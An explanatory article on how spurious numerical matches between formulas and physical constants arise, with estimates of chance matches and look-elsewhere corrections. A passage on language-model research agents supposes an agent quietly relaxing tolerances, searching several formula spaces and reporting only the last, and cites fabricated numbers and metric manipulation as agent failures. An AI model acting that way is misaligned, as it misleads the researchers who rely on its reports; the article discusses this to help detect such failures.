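# Detecting Spurious Numerical Coincidences Produced by Automated AI Research Agents

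## What a spurious numerical coincidence is

A numerical coincidence is a close agreement between the value of a formula and a target number, with no known reason for it. Physicists and amateurs have collected such agreements among the constants of nature since at least the 1920s. Research agents are AI systems that propose, run and report analyses with little human direction. They can now search for coincidences by writing a short program, and an agent that tries enough formulas will nearly always find one. It is hard to tell whether an agreement reflects a law or comes only from the size of the search.

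One of the constants that describe quarks illustrates the problem. Quarks, the particles that make up protons and neutrons, come in six kinds, and the weak nuclear force turns one kind into another. The Cabibbo–Kobayashi–Maskawa (CKM) matrix, a three-by-three table of numbers, gives the strength of each change. Four independent numbers, three angles and a phase δ, determine the whole table. The phase makes quarks and antiquarks behave differently, which physicists call CP violation. The Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, does not predict any of the four numbers, so experimenters measure them. The 2024 edition of the *Review of Particle Physics* gives δ as 1.147 ± 0.026 radians in its chapter "CKM Quark-Mixing Matrix".

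π − 2 is 1.1416 and the natural logarithm of π is 1.1447, both well inside the measured range. *Discovering the underlying analytic structure within Standard Model constants using artificial intelligence* (Chekanov and Kjellerstrand, 2025) lists these two and many more, including the difference between the top quark and W boson masses divided by the W boson mass, which is 1.1471. These expressions cannot all explain the phase's value. π − 2 and ln π are different numbers, so at most one can be exactly right, but they differ by only 0.003, about an eighth of the measurement's uncertainty.

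Newer data have not distinguished between the two formulas. *Precision-Era Reassessment of Modified Quark–Lepton Complementarity* (2026) quotes the 2026 fit to the CKM measurements, whose parameters put the phase near 1.154. If the uncertainty is about what it was in 2024, both formulas still match. But the central value has moved by more than twice the difference between the two formulas' values, and 2/√3 (1.1547) is now closer to it than any of the expressions above.

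### Target, tolerance and formula space

The target is the number that a formula is meant to reproduce, in this case the measured phase. The tolerance is the largest difference between formula and target that the searcher will accept as a match. Measurement error is a guide to the tolerance but does not determine it. The ±0.026 is one standard deviation, so even if the phase were exactly π − 2, a measurement with this error would miss it by more than 0.026 about one time in three. A searcher who wants to keep true formulas therefore widens the tolerance to two or three standard deviations, which also lets in more false ones.

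A loose tolerance can also make a formula appear to match when the data have already excluded it. The sum 4π³ + π² + π is about 137.0363, and the inverse of the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, is 137.035999. Chekanov and Kjellerstrand test their program on this pair with an uncertainty of 0.001 on the constant, and at that tolerance the two agree. But the gap of 0.0003 is more than 14,000 times the experimental uncertainty.

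A formula space is the set of all expressions that a searcher can build from stated numbers and operations, up to a stated size. For example, joining any two numbers from π and the whole numbers 1 to 10 by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division gives 484 expressions, counting repeats. Four of them match the 2024 phase to within 0.026: π − 2, 7/6, 8/7 and 9/8. The match with π − 2 is somewhat less striking because three ordinary fractions also match. Allowing logarithms would enlarge the space and add at least one more match, ln π.

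Only a number without units makes a fair target, because the value of any other quantity depends on the units chosen. The tau, a heavy relative of the electron, has a mass of 1.777 in the units particle physicists use and about 3.17 × 10⁻²⁷ in kilograms, and a searcher who can choose the unit can get any number. The acceleration of falling bodies on Earth is about 9.8 metres per second per second, close to π², which is 9.87, but it is about 32 in feet per second per second. One early proposal defined the metre as the length of a pendulum that takes one second for each swing, which would make the acceleration exactly π². The near match therefore reflects how the metre was chosen and reveals nothing about gravity. A dimensionless constant, such as the ratio of two masses, has the same value in every system of measurement, so at least the choice of unit cannot explain why a formula matches it.

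A searcher also chooses how to express the quantities being matched. Chekanov and Kjellerstrand made their masses dimensionless by dividing them by the mass of the ρ meson, a short-lived particle, partly because this brought the numbers into a range their program could handle. They acknowledge that the choice of divisor is somewhat arbitrary, and it affects the matches. Half the tau's mass divided by the ρ meson's is 1.146, which fits the phase, but dividing by the proton's mass instead gives 0.947. The phase is an angle, 1.147 in radians and 65.7 in degrees, and a searcher could also try to match its sine or tangent.

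### When a coincidence is spurious

A spurious numerical coincidence is one that holds only because many formulas, targets or tolerances were available to try. π − 2 and ln π are different numbers, so at least one of them must be spurious as an exact formula for the phase. Chekanov and Kjellerstrand think that most, if not all, of their matches are coincidental.

It is easy to underestimate how many numbers would seem like a striking match. In *A Cautionary Example Relating to the Interpretation of Numerical Results*, Uhlmann (2021) estimates a roughly one-in-a-million chance that the answer to a random problem matches a whole number to six or seven digits. But a student would be just as struck by an answer close to π, 2π, π/2 or √2, and each additional special number raises the chance of an impressive coincidence.

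Some coincidences turn out to have a reason. Charles Hermite noticed in 1859 that e raised to the power π√163 agrees with a whole number to twelve decimal places, and number theory explains this through a special property of 163. Other coincidences are only partly explained. The difference e^π − π is about 19.9991, and mathematicians can explain why it should lie near 20, but not why it lies about ten times nearer than their explanation requires. "No known reason" therefore describes what is known at a given date, and a match may stop counting as a numerical coincidence if a reason is found later. A spurious coincidence has no reason to discover, so a searcher cannot tell from a close match alone which kind they have found.

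Physical numerology is the search for formulas that reproduce measured constants of nature without deriving them from a theory, and physicists still practise it. Ciborowski (2026), in *Fine structure of fermion mixing and quark-mass hierarchies*, builds formulas from the golden ratio and from the geometry of regular polygons with five and seventeen sides. One formula gives 33.68 degrees for an angle that describes how neutrinos, which are very light particles, mix with one another, and a second construction in the paper gives 33.77 degrees. The measured angle is uncertain by about 0.7 degrees, so, as Ciborowski points out, experiments cannot currently distinguish between the two values. Ciborowski does not treat numerical agreement alone as evidence of a law, and acknowledges that existing measurements helped to suggest the patterns.

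### Errors and approximations that resemble it

Repeating a calculation correctly removes an arithmetic error but not a spurious coincidence. Uhlmann gives an example that falls between the two. Common mathematical software displays arcsin(1 + sin 11) − sin 11, with angles in radians, as 1, but the true value is slightly larger. The sine of 11 is very nearly −1 because 11 is very nearly 7π/2, which is the old approximation of π by 22/7 in another form. So 1 + sin 11 is about 0.00001, and the arcsine of such a small number x is about x + x³/6. Subtracting sin 11 then leaves 1 plus an excess of roughly 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁶. The software is correct to the digits it displays, but a reader makes a mistake by taking "1.0000000000000000" to mean "exactly 1". Calculating more digits immediately shows the difference, whereas getting more digits for the phase of the quark matrix would take years of experiment.

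Fabricated data are a different fault. In *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics*, Reed, Daly and colleagues (2026) list invented numbers among the common failures of language models and ask that every numerical claim an agent makes be traceable to code it ran. This is a good rule, but π − 2 satisfies it, because the measured value is in the published tables and one line of code reproduces the formula's value.

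People who use an approximation claim only that it is close to the number it replaces. The fraction 22/7 gives π to within 0.04%, and engineers treat 2¹⁰ as 1,000 with an error of 2.4%. A physicist could likewise use π − 2 to remember the phase, but presenting the match as a discovery about quarks would be a problem.

Overfitting is the problem most similar to a spurious coincidence. A curve with many adjustable coefficients can pass near every point in a data set by following the noise, and it then does badly on new points from the same source. Analysts can guard against this by fitting the curve to some of the points and testing it on the rest. Symbolic regression, the automated search for a formula that fits data, usually allows such a test because it works with many pairs of inputs and outputs. When the task is to identify a constant, as Chekanov and Kjellerstrand explain, the program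 has only one pair to learn from. There is no second δ on which to test the formula. The searcher was free to choose the formula, but π − 2 has no adjustable coefficients, so the usual warning sign of overfitting, a long list of fitted parameters, is missing.

### Systems that search for formulas

The simplest method is exhaustive enumeration. A program writes down every expression in the formula space, computes each value and keeps those within the tolerance. The 484 expressions listed above are a small example. With enumeration, the searcher knows exactly what the program tried, but the amount of computation grows quickly. Adding a third number and a second operation, with both ways of placing the brackets, raises the number of expressions from 484 to more than 42,000.

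Genetic programming searches for a close match by repeatedly selecting and altering expressions, without listing every possible one. Chekanov and Kjellerstrand's program starts with 1,000 random expressions, keeps those whose values are closest to the target, and replaces the rest with new expressions made from earlier ones, mainly by crossover and mutation. Crossover exchanges parts between two expressions, so π − 3 and 5/ln π might become π − ln π and 5/3. Mutation changes one part at random, so π − 3, a poor match for the phase, could become π − 2. The cycle repeats until an expression falls within the tolerance or time runs out. A close final match is largely a result of this procedure, because the program selects for closeness to whatever number the user enters, whether or not a law lies behind that number.

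The newest kind is the language-model agent, a language model with tools, file access and a loop that keeps it working. Reed and colleagues describe the closed-loop form, in which the model proposes candidate solutions, a fixed program scores them, and the model reviews the scores and plans the next round. Such loops can test far more candidates than a person could by hand. An agent set to work on physical constants can write an enumeration or a genetic program as one step, and it can rewrite the code when the results are poor. It might add logarithms after the four basic operations have produced nothing, switch from an angle to its sine, or relax the tolerance from half a percent to one percent, each of which enlarges the search.

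Reed and colleagues list premature commitment and the promotion of unphysical models among the known weaknesses of AI research agents, and they recommend freezing the key metrics so that an agent cannot manipulate them. Freezing a metric fixes the tolerance but does not limit how many formulas the agent can test against it. In an enumeration, anyone can read the formula space in the code, but an agent may have searched several spaces in turn and may describe only the last one in its final report.

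### Checking a proof and judging a fit

In mathematics, a computer can settle whether a result is correct. A proof checker is a program that tests whether each line of a formal proof follows from earlier lines by the permitted rules. If every line passes, the theorem holds, regardless of how many earlier attempts failed. Reed and colleagues contrast this with physics, where models usually involve some approximation and researchers have to judge by measurement and experience whether it is sound.

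Proving that a formula nearly matches a measured number does not show whether the formula explains that number. For example, a proof checker would certify that π − 2 differs from the measured phase, 1.147, by less than 0.026. It would certify the same for ln π, and also that π − 2 and ln π are unequal. The claim that either formula explains the phase is a claim about nature, and the arithmetic is the same whether that claim is true or false.

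Ordinary quality control has the same limit. Reed and colleagues want agents to test their code, check units and uncertainties, and hand their results to independent agents that have not seen the first agent's reasoning and preferably run on a different language model. These precautions catch many real mistakes. If agents applied them to π − 2, they would find working code, no units to get wrong and a difference well within the measurement error, and the second agent would also obtain 1.1416. The list also includes a check of physical plausibility, which could raise an objection, but that check again depends on the reviewer's judgement. To judge the match, a reviewer needs two facts that the equation does not contain: how many other formulas the searcher would have accepted, and how much of the range of possible values those formulas would have matched between them.

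## How many numbers a set of formulas can match by chance

A searcher can estimate in advance how many false matches a set of formulas will produce. The estimate depends on how many different values the formulas give, how widely those values spread, and how loose the tolerance is.

The calculation is easiest on a logarithmic scale. With a relative tolerance of ±ε, a value matches if it is between 1 − ε and 1 + ε times the target. For small ε, that window is about 2ε wide on a natural log scale, whether the target is 0.5 or 5,000. One unit on this scale is a factor of e, about 2.718, so the numbers from 1 to 1,000 take up 6.9 units.

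### The expected number of matches

Suppose that a formula space has N distinct values and that they lie evenly over L units of natural logarithm. Each unit then holds N/L values, and a window 2ε wide holds on average

λ = 2εN/L

of them. This λ is the expected number of chance matches. Any one value has a chance of 2ε/L of falling inside the window, so it misses with probability 1 − 2ε/L. If the values are independent, the chance that all N of them miss is (1 − 2ε/L)^N, which is very nearly e^(−λ) when the window is narrow. The chance of at least one match is therefore 1 − e^(−λ). That is about 1% when λ is 0.01, 63% when λ is 1 and 95% when λ is 3.

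The small formula space from the previous section, in which one of four operations joins two numbers from π and 1 to 10, can serve as a test. Its 484 expressions have only 149 distinct positive values; for example, 2 × 6, 3 × 4 and 10 + 2 all equal 12. The values run from 0.1 to 100, a range of 6.9 natural-log units. The CKM phase, 1.147 ± 0.026, has a tolerance of 2.3%, so the expected number of matches, λ, is 2 × 0.0227 × 149/6.9, or about 0.98. The chance of at least one match is then 62%, and the space contains four matches.

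The estimate is too low because the values are not evenly spread. Ratios of small whole numbers are often near 1, and 35 of the 149 values lie between 0.5 and 1.5, where an even spread would put about 22. Using this local density raises λ to 1.6. In general, the N/L in the formula should be the density of values near the target.

N must also count distinct values. Different expressions can give the same number, so counting expressions can make N far too high. In *Criteria for the numerical constant recognition*, Odrzywolek (2020) listed every valid key sequence up to a certain length on four imaginary calculators. On a ten-key calculator modelled on the core language of the algebra program Mathematica, only 8% of the valid sequences gave a new number. On a 36-key scientific calculator, 49% did.

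The assumption that matches are independent can also fail. π − 2 and 8/7 differ by only 0.0013, so a target that matches one of them to within 0.026 nearly always matches the other. Such clusters do not change the average number of matches, but they concentrate the matches on fewer targets, so the chance that a given target has any match is lower than 1 − e^(−λ).

### Counting every formula of one shape

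Coverage is the share of possible target values that at least one formula matches within the tolerance. Amir, Lemeshko and Tokieda (2016) measured it in *Surprises in numerical expressions of physical constants*. They used 14 constants: the whole numbers 1 to 9, π, e, the Euler–Mascheroni constant γ (0.5772), the golden ratio (1.618) and its reciprocal (0.618). They combined these with seven operations: addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, powers, roots and logarithms to any base. They generated all 14³ × 7² = 134,456 expressions of the form g(f(A, B), C), where operation f joins two constants and operation g joins the result to a third.

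Amir and colleagues used target numbers with one digit after the decimal point, so 1836.1 counts as a five-digit number, and a formula's value had to agree with the target in every digit. The formulas matched all the one-digit and two-digit numbers, about 86% of the three-digit numbers, and only 1.2% of the five-digit numbers. The researchers conclude that a simple expression for a constant known to three or four digits "need not get us excited".

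There are 90,000 five-digit numbers from 1000.0 to 9999.9, so 134,456 expressions would be enough to cover them all if the values fell in the right places. But most of the values are much smaller. Amir and colleagues counted about 2,000 between 1,000 and 10,000, which could cover at most 2.2% of the numbers there. They actually cover 1.2%, or about 1,100 numbers, because many of the 2,000 values coincide with one another.

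On a logarithmic scale, the values formed a rough bell shape with a sharp peak at exactly 1, because subtraction, division and powers produce 1 in many different ways. Odrzywolek found a similar concentration among the first 20,000 real numbers from the imaginary calculators and fitted a curve to it. On that curve, a set of N values has a density of N/(π(1 + u²)) per unit of natural logarithm, where u is the natural logarithm of the target. The L in the formula for λ therefore becomes π(1 + u²), which is about 3.1 for a target near 1 and about 181 for a target near 1,836. The same formulas thus give nearly 60 times fewer chance matches at the larger number.

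The curve also roughly fits a formula space that Odrzywolek did not use. For 134,456 values, it predicts that about 1,500 lie between 1,000 and 10,000, and Amir and colleagues counted about 2,000.

### Lenz's formula for the proton-to-electron mass ratio

In 1951 Friedrich Lenz pointed out in *Physical Review* that 6π⁵ is 1836.12, which matched the best measurement at the time of the proton's mass divided by the electron's (1836.12 ± 0.05). The formula belongs to the space that Amir and colleagues searched, and they judge from the 1.2% coverage that the match should be at least mildly surprising.

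The Particle Data Group (2026) now gives the ratio much more precisely, as 1836.152673426 with an uncertainty of 0.000000032. The formula 6π⁵ gives 1836.1181, which is too low by 0.0346, or about 1.9 parts in 100,000. The 2,000 values between 1,000 and 10,000 span 2.3 units of natural logarithm, or about 870 values per unit. With this relative difference as the tolerance, λ is 2 × 0.000019 × 870, or about 0.03. Counting only the roughly 1,100 distinct values lowers λ to about 0.02.

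The tolerance in the formula should never be smaller than the measurement error. In 1951 the match looked better because the measured value was within 0.002 of 6π⁵. The true ratio could easily have been 0.05 away from the measured one, so the close agreement in the last digits was partly luck in the measurement. A tolerance of 0.05 gives a λ of nearly 0.05, whereas using the 0.002 gap would give only about 0.002.

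Later measurements ruled out exact equality. Amir and colleagues quote a 2015 value with an uncertainty of 0.00000075, which lies about 46,000 standard deviations from 6π⁵. With the present uncertainty, the distance is more than a million standard deviations. Lenz's formula was therefore false as a law, although the match was mildly surprising. λ gives the chance of such a match when no law exists, so a 3% chance does not make a law 97% likely. The 3% also applies to a single target, and the chance grows when a searcher tries many constants.

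One formula that closely resembles Lenz's does have a theoretical basis. The heat radiated by a perfectly black body depends on a numerical factor of 40.8026, which agrees with 2π⁵/15 to seven figures. Amir and colleagues explain that Max Planck's theory of radiation yields 2π⁵/15 exactly.

### How coverage grows

Amir and colleagues repeated their count with a larger stock of constants, adding many named after mathematicians. Coverage of five-digit numbers rose from 1.2% to 42%, which corresponds to a roughly 45-fold increase in λ, from 0.012 to 0.54. Each expression has three places for a constant, so the number of expressions grows as the cube of the number of constants. If the new constants behaved like the old ones, expanding the stock from 14 to about 50 would explain the whole increase in λ.

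Longer expressions have a similar effect. Adding a fourth constant and a third operation to the form g(f(A, B), C) multiplies the number of expressions by 14 × 7, or 98, even without other placements of the brackets. If most of the new values are distinct, the searcher can match a typical target to about two more digits.

A puzzle that Erich Friedman set in 2004 shows this growth with exact counts. The task is to approximate a constant such as π using each of the digits 1 to n once, with the four basic operations, powers, brackets and decimal points. *Certified pandigital approximations of π, γ, δ and e* (Bendjema Garcia, 2026) gives the best formula for each n up to 9, with a computer proof that it is the best. It also counts the distinct values near π and calculates the expected distance from π to the nearest one if they were scattered at random.

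| Digits used | Distinct values within 5% of π | Error expected by chance | Error of the best formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 21 | 0.0071 | 0.0083 |
| 1 to 4 | 900 | 0.00017 | 0.00003 |
| 1 to 5 | 46,260 | 0.0000034 | 0.0000059 |
| 1 to 6 | 4,234,516 | 0.000000037 | 0.000000014 |

Each extra digit multiplies the number of values by between 40 and 90, and the best error shrinks in proportion. Bendjema Garcia made the same comparison for γ and for Feigenbaum's constant from chaos theory (4.669), and for a stricter version of the puzzle in which the digits must stay in order. Of 42 cases, 39 fell within the range that should hold 90% of them, and the other three were all worse approximations than chance predicted. This is good evidence that the random model can predict the best formula's error from the number of values, even though fixed arithmetic produces those values. However, 15 of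 the 42 predictions rely on extrapolated counts.

The model fails for e. Using the digits 1 to 9, Daniel Bamberger found in 2024 that (1 + .2^(9^(6×7)))^(5^(3^84)) agrees with e to about 8.4 × 10³⁹ decimal places, whereas the best formula for π with the same digits is correct to about 13. No number of formulas could explain such a close match by chance. It occurs because (1 + 1/N)^N approaches e as N grows, and Bamberger's formula has this form with N = 5^(3^84), which also equals 5^(9^(6×7)). Mathematicians know of no comparable limit for π that uses only these operations and real numbers, so Bendjema Garcia regards the approximations of π as numerical coincidences.

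Exact differential equations can be recovered from numerical data by replacing measured ratios with fractions, and *Vitrify Exact Learning* (2026) gives the risk of a false replacement. A random number between 0 and 1 has a probability of about 0.6τH² of lying within a tolerance τ of a fraction whose numerator and denominator are at most H. This follows from the expected-match formula, since there are about 0.3H² such fractions and each matches any number in a window 2τ wide. At a tolerance of 0.0001, the expected number of matches reaches one when H is about 130.

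Because coverage grows so quickly, matches soon mean little as a search gets larger. Odrzywolek recommends stopping once the number of distinct formulas tested exceeds 1/σ, where σ is the relative error of the target. For a target near 1, λ is about 0.64 at this limit, which gives a 47% chance of a false match. The limit for the CKM phase is only 44 formulas, while Chekanov and Kjellerstrand's genetic program begins with 1,000 random expressions. For the proton-to-electron mass ratio, which has a relative error of 1.7 parts in 100 billion, the limit is more than 50 billion formulas.

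### Tools that turn a number into formulas

An inverse symbolic calculator takes a number and returns formulas whose values are close to it. Mathematicians use these tools, which Stoutemyer (2021) surveys in *How to hunt wild constants*, to guess an exact expression for a number they have computed only approximately. They can then try to prove the guess. Stoutemyer calls a formula that matches the known digits but not the exact value an "impostor".

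Some tools look the number up in a table. The Inverse Symbolic Calculator, which Simon Plouffe, Jonathan and Peter Borwein and others built, has about 30 million entries. It ignores the position of the decimal point, so all its entries fall within a factor of ten, or 2.3 units of natural logarithm. If they were spread evenly on this logarithmic scale, a number near 5.12 should match about 250 entries when the user types five digits and two or three when the user types seven. Stoutemyer's tests gave both higher and lower counts. Typing 5.1235 returned 38 matches and 5.1236 returned 360, while 5.123557 returned only the correct formula and 5.123558 returned six wrong ones.

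Searching a larger table requires more digits. Plouffe's own table had about 80 billion entries by January 2022. If they are spread in the same way, a user would have to supply about eleven digits to bring the expected number of chance matches below one. Mathematicians can often compute that many, but the CKM phase has been measured to only two or three.

Other tools build their formulas during the search. RIES, a free program by Robert Munafo, makes one table of expressions from ordinary constants and another by applying operations to the target, then looks for values that appear in both. With a million entries in each table, it can test up to a million million combinations. In one run that Stoutemyer describes, RIES compared about 8 million expressions on one side with 9 million on the other, making 7.3 × 10¹³ possible equations, in 204 seconds on an ordinary computer. The ries-rs project's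 *ries 1.1.1* is a newer version that other software can call as a library.

The target in that run was the sum of an infinite series, about 7.08957736. RIES prints a formula only if it is closer than every earlier one, so its output shows how chance matches improve as expressions grow. The error was 0.05 for π + 4, 0.0002 for 4√π, and 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ after a dozen more formulas. The next formula had an error of only 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, about 26,000 times smaller. According to Odrzywolek, each new best approximation in a chance sequence typically has about a third of the error of the one before, so such a sudden drop is a sign that the search has found the exact expression. In 2014 a RIES user found the candidate π/(e^π − 1) − (1 − π/2) for another series in the same way.

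WolframAlpha, a question-answering website, relies mostly on a different method, an integer-relation algorithm. The algorithm looks for whole numbers that, when multiplied by chosen constants and added together, give a sum very close to zero. Stoutemyer tested WolframAlpha on (1 − 2√3 + π)/(1 + √3 + π). With ten correct digits, it returned only impostors. With eleven, it returned the right formula and two impostors that fitted the digits about equally well. With 18, it returned the right formula and two new impostors. Stoutemyer therefore advises users to enter more digits and see which formula persists.

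These tools are much less useful for physical constants. When Amir and colleagues entered 1836.1 into an online version of the Inverse Symbolic Calculator, it returned far more complicated formulas than 6π⁵, such as 10,000 times a Bessel function evaluated at 151/16, but not 6π⁵ itself. Someone who saw only that output might wrongly conclude that no simple formula matches.

A strict tolerance can also hide a real connection. The mathematician John McKay noticed that 196,884, a number from one branch of mathematics, is one more than 196,883, a number from an apparently unrelated branch. The near match led to the theory of monstrous moonshine. *Number Search Engine via NN Embeddings* proposes training a neural network to find such pairs across the scientific literature. It notes that accepting every difference of one would be useless, because small numbers such as 1 and 2 are so common.

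### Comparing a target with its neighbours

The formula for λ requires an estimate of how many distinct values lie near the target. Vanchurin's *Numerical search for a fundamental theory* proposes a method that avoids this estimate. The searcher finds the simplest formula for the target and for each of several hundred neighbouring intervals of the same width on either side. If most of the neighbours have equally simple formulas, the target's formula is unremarkable. The neighbours have almost the same density of values as the target, so the comparison automatically allows for clustering near 1 and for expressions that repeat a value.

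One way to measure a formula's complexity is to count its operations, as Vanchurin does. Expressions may use π, e and 1, joined by the four basic operations, and a second version of the search also allows square roots. The numerical complexity of an interval is the fewest operations needed to write an expression whose value falls inside it.

One of Vanchurin's targets was the Weinberg angle, which describes how the electromagnetic and weak forces mix. Its value was 0.48290 ± 0.00005 in the data used, and 2/(1 + π) is 0.48291. The formula needs three operations, since the 2 has to be built as 1 + 1. Of 300 neighbouring intervals, five (1.7%) could be matched with three or fewer operations. When Vanchurin allowed square roots, the share rose to 4.7%, because more of the neighbours then had simple formulas.

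The second target, the strength of the weak force at a standard energy (0.6520 ± 0.0001), gave the opposite result. With the four basic operations, its complexity was typical of its neighbourhood. With square roots added, the program found √π/e, which is 0.65205, and only 2% of intervals had a formula that simple. Whether this constant looks special therefore depends on whether square roots are allowed. The 1.7% for the Weinberg angle is also only a rough figure, because it comes from just five intervals out of 300.

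Vanchurin does not propose either formula as a law and says that only better measurements could settle the question. The method also takes more computation when the target is precise, because a narrow interval may contain no short formula. Vanchurin's program, which could search expressions with up to six operations, found none that matched the fine-structure constant within experimental uncertainty.

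## Correcting for the number of attempts

Physicists who search for new particles have the same problem as people who search for formulas. The physicists look for a surplus of events at many possible masses, and chance alone will usually produce one somewhere. To correct for this, they start with two probabilities.

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as striking as the observed one if no real effect exists. The local p-value refers to a single attempt that the searcher fixed in advance, such as one mass or one formula. The global p-value is the probability that at least one attempt in the whole search produces a result at least that striking. The trials factor is the global p-value divided by the local one. Physicists usually express p-values as a number of standard deviations (σ). A p-value of about 1 in 740 is 3σ, and one of about 1 in 3.5 million is 5σ.

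### From local to global

The simplest correction is the Bonferroni bound. If a searcher makes N attempts and the best of them has a local p-value of p, the global p-value is at most N × p. This holds whether or not the attempts are independent, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. If the attempts are independent, the global p-value is exactly 1 − (1 − p)^N (the Šidák correction). For 100 attempts at p = 1%, the bound is 100% and the exact value is 63%. At p = 0.001%, both are about 0.1%. N × p is also the expected number of matches, λ, from the previous section, and 1 − e^(−λ) approximates the exact formula.

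Related formulas are not independent attempts. For example, testing both π − 2 and 8/7 gives hardly more chance of a match than testing one. Dependence can also raise the chance of a match. Two different fractions with denominators b and d must differ by at least 1/(bd), so fractions of small whole numbers are spread more evenly over the possible targets than random numbers would be. In the 484-expression space of the earlier sections, a tolerance of 2.3% covers 94% of the targets between 0.5 and 1.5 on a logarithmic scale, while the formula for independent attempts would give 78%.

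When the attempts depend on one another in complicated ways, the searcher can estimate the global p-value by repeating the whole search on many artificial data sets that contain no effect. The estimate is the share of these searches whose best result is at least as good as the best result from the real data. Dividing it by the local p-value gives the trials factor, which serves as an effective number of independent attempts.

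*The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) describes a scan of simulated data for a bump of fixed width at 350 positions. For a bump of about 3.2σ, the Bonferroni bound implies a trials factor of 350, but the simulations gave about 50. The positions were a seventh of the bump's width apart, so tests at neighbouring positions used almost the same events.

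Bonferroni limits the chance of making even one false claim. A searcher who wants a shortlist for further study can accept a few false entries, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false entries to a chosen level α. It ranks the N p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most kα/N, and keeps the first k results. Grosso and colleagues compared the two methods on simulated searches of 50 data sets, ten of which contained a signal, with α at 5%. Bonferroni found 3.4 of the ten signals on average and Benjamini–Hochberg found 4.9, but Benjamini–Hochberg produced a false entry in 22% of the searches, compared with 4% for Bonferroni.

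### The look-elsewhere effect

Particle physicists call the need for such a correction the look-elsewhere effect. For example, a new particle that decays into two photons adds events near its mass to an otherwise smooth background. If theory does not predict the mass, physicists scan a range of masses and report the largest excess.

Simulation is slow when the excess is large, because measuring a global p-value at the 5σ level takes about ten million simulated experiments. Gross and Vitells (2010), in *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics*, showed how to manage with about a hundred:

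1. For each mass m in the range, calculate q(m), which measures how much better the data fit background plus a particle of that mass than background alone. In the simplest case q is the square of the local significance, so 5σ corresponds to q = 25.
2. Simulate about 100 experiments that contain only background, and calculate the curve q(m) for each.
3. Count how many times each curve rises through a low level c₀, and take the average. In the worked example c₀ is 0.5 and the average is 4.34.
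4. Scale this average up to the observed level c. According to a result by the statistician R. B. Davies, the expected number of upward crossings shrinks by a factor of e^(−(c − c₀)/2) when the fit has one adjustable signal strength.
5. Add the scaled number to the local p-value. The sum is an upper bound on the global p-value.

The bound works because a curve can exceed a high level only if it starts above it or crosses it on the way up. For a local 5σ excess in the example, the expected number of crossings is 4.34 × e^(−12.25), or about 0.000021. The local p-value, which in this version of the test counts shortfalls as well as excesses, is 0.00000057, so the trials factor is about 37. At 3σ the factor is about 24. It grows with the size of the excess because the search also adjusts the mass to the exact top of each fluctuation. Gross and Vitells compared the bound with about a million simulated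 experiments and found excellent agreement for large excesses.

This shortcut does not work for formulas. It requires q to change smoothly from one mass to the next, but changing one symbol in an expression can change its value by any amount. A search over formulas therefore has to use the Bonferroni bound, a direct count of coverage or a simulation of the whole search.

A real signal can remain significant after the correction. When the ATLAS experiment at the Large Hadron Collider discovered the Higgs boson in 2012, the local significance was 5.9σ and the global significance was 5.1σ, which corresponds to a trials factor of about 100. Physicists adopted the usual 5σ threshold for a discovery partly because nobody could count all the attempts. As Grosso and colleagues recount, Arthur Rosenfeld estimated in 1968 that physicists were producing at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. At that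 rate, they could expect hundreds of 3σ flukes and several 4σ flukes a year, but a 5σ fluke only about once in 35 years.

### The 750 GeV excess

In December 2015, ATLAS and CMS, another experiment at the same collider, announced a surplus of photon pairs with a combined mass near 750 GeV. The ATLAS collaboration's *Search for resonances in diphoton events at √s=13 TeV* (2016) gives a local significance of 3.9σ, or a chance of about 1 in 21,000. The search covered masses from 200 to 2,000 GeV and a range of possible widths for the bump. The collaboration ran the same search on simulated background and put the global significance at 2.1σ, or about 1 in 56, so the trials factor was about 370.

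The CMS excess was weaker. *LHC 750 GeV Diphoton excess in a radiative seesaw model* (2015) quotes local significances of 2.8σ to 2.9σ and a global significance below 1σ, rising to 3.4σ local and 1.6σ global when CMS included its older data.

Two experiments had seen an excess at nearly the same mass, so interest was reasonable. Once one experiment has singled out a mass, a second that checks the same mass needs little or no correction for the rest of the range. *First interpretation of the 750 GeV di-photon resonance at the LHC* (2015) put the combined global significance above 3σ and called the excess "strong evidence for new physics". Theorists wrote roughly 500 papers about the excess. In August 2016 both experiments reported that it was absent from about four times as much new data.

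A result with a global probability of 1 in 56 is not unusual for a laboratory that carries out hundreds of searches, since about two in every hundred would produce one by chance. The ATLAS figure accounted for the masses and widths within one search, but not for every choice made in that search. Davis, Fairbairn and colleagues (2016) replaced ATLAS's background curve with a more flexible one in *The Significance of the 750 GeV Fluctuation in the ATLAS Run 2*, and the local significance fell from 3.9σ to 2σ.

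Grosso and colleagues therefore ask physicists to state what "elsewhere" includes whenever they report a global p-value. A critic who lacks this information can correct for only part of the search. *Comment on "Accumulating Evidence for the Associate Production of a Neutral Scalar"* (2021) disputes a claimed particle at 151 GeV. The proponents had assumed a trials factor of 5, but a simulation of the mass scan gave about 12. The critics could not correct for the proponents' choice of data sets and statistical tests because they did not know the original analysis plan.

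### Layers of attempts in a formula search

The number of expressions tried in a formula search is the easiest part of the attempt count to measure, but the number of targets also counts. The nine masses of the quarks and charged leptons (the electron, muon and tau) give 36 ratios, before counting squares, products or differences.

Using ratios removes the choice of unit but not the choice of energy scale, because a quark's mass depends on the energy at which physicists define it. For example, the product of the bottom quark and muon masses, divided by the product of the strange quark and tau masses, is 3.14 at the Z boson's mass, about 91 GeV. In *Level-Four Modular Symmetry Selected by the Harmonic Pattern*, Barger (2026) reports that this ratio falls to 2.96 at a million GeV and 2.88 at a billion GeV if no new particles affect it. A searcher who can choose the energy can therefore make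 the ratio exactly 3. Barger's formula gives 3.17, which fits at the Z mass but would miss by about ten standard deviations at a billion GeV.

Doubling the tolerance also doubles the expected number of chance matches, and so does a second run that tries as many new formulas as the first. The table tracks a search that starts with only a 1% chance of a false match.

| Search | Expected chance matches | Chance of at least one |
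|---|---|---|
| One formula space, one target | 0.01 | 1% |
| The same formulas on 20 targets | 0.2 | 18% |
| Each target at three energy scales | 0.6 | 45% |
| Tolerance widened from 1σ to 2σ | 1.2 | 70% |
| A second run with as many new formulas | 2.4 | 91% |

None of these steps looks excessive, but together they multiply the expected number of matches by 240. The right-hand column treats the attempts as independent, which overstates the effect of some steps. Ratios of charged-lepton masses, for example, hardly change with energy, so trying three energy scales adds few new chances of a match.

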